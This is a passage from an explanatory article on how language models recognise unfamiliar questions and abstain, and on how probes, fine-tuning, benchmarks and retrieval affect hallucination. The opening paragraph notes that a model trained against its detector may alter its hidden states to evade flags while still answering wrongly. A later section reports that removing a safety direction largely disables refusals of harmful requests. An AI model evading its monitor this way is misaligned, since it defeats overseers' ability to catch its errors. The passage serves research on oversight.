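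Some users will also try to get around a detector. They might word a question so that an invented thing resembles something well known, or keep rewording it until the system answers. Adversarial changes to images raised the norms in image classifiers, so a high norm isn't proof of familiarity when someone has an incentive to produce it. Developers can create a similar problem by accident if they train a model to avoid its detector's flags, because the model may learn to change its hidden states while still giving the same wrong answers.

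The practical safeguard against most of these changes is to keep a set of questions with known answers and rerun it after each change to the model or prompt. Users of a closed model can't run this check, because the provider doesn't expose the hidden states. They can pass the text to an open model and read its hidden states instead, as Obeso and colleagues did with their probes. But the signal would then reflect whether the open model recognises the subject, and its knowledge may have different gaps from the closed model's.

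### Recognising a name and declining to answer

Some models already contain something like a familiarity detector. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a mechanism switches off the default refusal when a name is familiar. The model can answer which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

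The same failure happens without any interference. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. The features for known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. For a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

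An external familiarity detector would probably have let the Karpathy question through too, because it would duplicate the model's own check and miss the same cases. Such a detector is more useful for a model that lacks this check or doesn't act on it.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be one of those. SelfAware is a collection of 3,369 questions, of which about 1,030 have no knowable answer because they concern the future, for example, or matters of opinion. At layer 15, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt separates the two kinds with an accuracy of 97%, averaged over both. The model's behaviour is another matter:

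| | Answered | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 1,696 | 641 | 27% |
| Unanswerable questions | 780 | 252 | 24% |

The model declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what the probe detected. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined. If the probe does detect whether a question is answerable, as it seems to, a separate program could use it to decide when to withhold the model's answer.

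That conclusion needs some caution. The answerable questions come from trivia collections, while the others were written for SelfAware to be unanswerable. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the style of the question, much as Dubanowska and colleagues' probe detected business data by its format. A small language model classified which responses were refusals, and only 15 of its classifications were checked by hand. A thoughtful reply to a question of opinion also counts as a failure to abstain here, although it isn't a hallucination.

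A model may also refuse either because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. *Two Refusals or One?* tested whether these two kinds of refusal share a direction in Llama. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.05 across layers and a maximum of 0.18. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while the rate of "I don't know" answers went from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. A detector trained on refusals in general would therefore mix safety refusals with admissions of ignorance.

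At the best layer, a probe identified the "I don't know" direction with 100% accuracy on new examples, but removing that direction had only a weak effect on behaviour. The model may not rely on this information, even though it is easy to read from the hidden state, or it may also store it elsewhere.

Ferrando and colleagues changed a chat model's refusals using directions for known and unknown names. They had found these directions with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, which had no chat training. They suggest that chat training connected an existing mechanism for recognising names to refusal. If so, how well a model abstains depends on whether its later training made that connection.

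### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say

The later training, called fine-tuning, uses a much smaller set of examples to teach a model how to respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a few unfamiliar examples matter far more for abstention than the rest. Answering these examples requires knowledge that the model never picked up in its original training.

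During fine-tuning, the model can learn to connect a familiar question with an answer it already has. It has little relevant knowledge for an unfamiliar question, so it reduces its training error by learning a blind guess, the response that best fits such examples on average. It gives the same guess when it is later asked another unfamiliar question. This is close to the constant prediction in the image classifiers that Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied, except that the constant comes from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and not from the whole training set.

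A multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B shows the effect. One model was trained on questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. The other model's training data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. When tested on new questions, both models favoured the correct letter if the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

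For trivia questions, Kang, Wallace and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned it with three sets of labels:

| Labels in fine-tuning | Response to unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | mostly "I don't know" |
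| The same share of "I don't know", regardless of familiarity | a mixture that doesn't depend on familiarity |

The first row is surprising because every label in it was true. Training a model on true answers it has no way of knowing teaches it to produce something that looks like an answer. The last row shows that adding refusals to the training data isn't enough either. They have to be attached to questions whose answers this particular model doesn't know. Those questions differ between models, so expert answers that suit a large model could teach a smaller one to invent facts.

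Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for its own answers, gave the same pattern. The reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, it was never better than guessing, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, answering was the better choice only if the chance of being right was above 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The model learned this threshold from the rewards, so nobody had to set one or read its hidden states.

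The problem can also affect reward models, which developers often train to score a language model's long answers. A reward model may lack the relevant facts too. If its unfamiliar training examples were all true, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained reward models not to overestimate such claims. Language models trained with them wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

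Fine-tuning still has the same limits as a familiarity signal, which may be why Cheang and colleagues' refusal tuning barely worked on associated hallucinations. A false association seems familiar to the model, so it doesn't trigger the default response for unfamiliar questions.

### How often current models abstain

Training has made a large but uneven difference in practice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that originally contained 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

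The benchmark's hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June 2026, lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

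A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question rather than by knowing much. Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate on an earlier version of the benchmark, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Version 1.1, released in October, removed questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Its two headline scores are enough to estimate how often two leading models were right and wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so about 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong. The last three columns show each model's score if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0, 1 or 4.

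| Model | Right | Wrong | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 40 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is better if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon is better once the penalty exceeds about half the reward for a right answer. The prompt included no such penalties, however, and the models might have abstained more often if told that an error carried a penalty of 4.

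These differences also affect how much adding a detector could help. Gemini 4 Carbon gives few wrong answers for a detector to catch, so even a small rate of false alarms would do more harm than good. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the model's right answers, the model would lose about 6 points, more than the 5 it could gain from having every error caught with a penalty of 1 per error. The same detector could be very valuable for a model that almost never abstains.

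### Looking the answer up

A refusal avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer. A system that can search for documents has another option, known as retrieval. Suppose a search leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and its time and fees reduce the reward by 0.1. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −4, the expected reward for searching is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4. Since abstaining earns 0, the option to search raises the probability of being right needed to answer from memory from 80% to 4.4 ÷ 5 = 88%.

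A false alarm also does less damage if the system searches instead of refusing. In the example with 100 questions, refusing the 37 flagged ones gives up about 5 right answers. Searching for those 37 gives about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones overall, compared with 52 and 48 without a detector. The reward rises from −17 with refusal to about +1 with search, before any deduction for the searches.

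Searching for all 100 would do much better still, with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and a reward of 50. The detector's only advantage would then be fewer searches, which on these figures would be worthwhile only if each search reduced the reward by more than about 0.77. The detector does worse because, again, it leaves the associated hallucinations among the answers from memory. A familiarity signal is therefore a poor reason not to search unless searches are slow or expensive, or errors matter less.

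Cheang and colleagues likewise recommend combining language models with fact-checkers or retrieval. A search could find that Obama was born in Honolulu even though the name, the activation norm and the model's confidence all look ordinary.

A model that can search still needs knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues note that it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently, and that a poorly calibrated model may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. In their first test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. They suggest that models like this may suit systems with search tools because such models are good at recognizing which questions not to answer from memory.

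Alnuhait and colleagues tried a third response, correcting the model instead of having it abstain or search. When their detector predicted an error, a second small network changed the hidden state at the end of the question before the model began to answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the answers were on average 34.4% more factual than without the change, and the procedure added about 1.2% to the time needed to write an answer. But changing the hidden state can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so this method is more promising when the model has the knowledge but fails to use it.

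A model can also misread the text it retrieves, as in the RAGTruth example of the restaurant's free WiFi. A familiarity signal measured at the restaurant's name would not help in that case.
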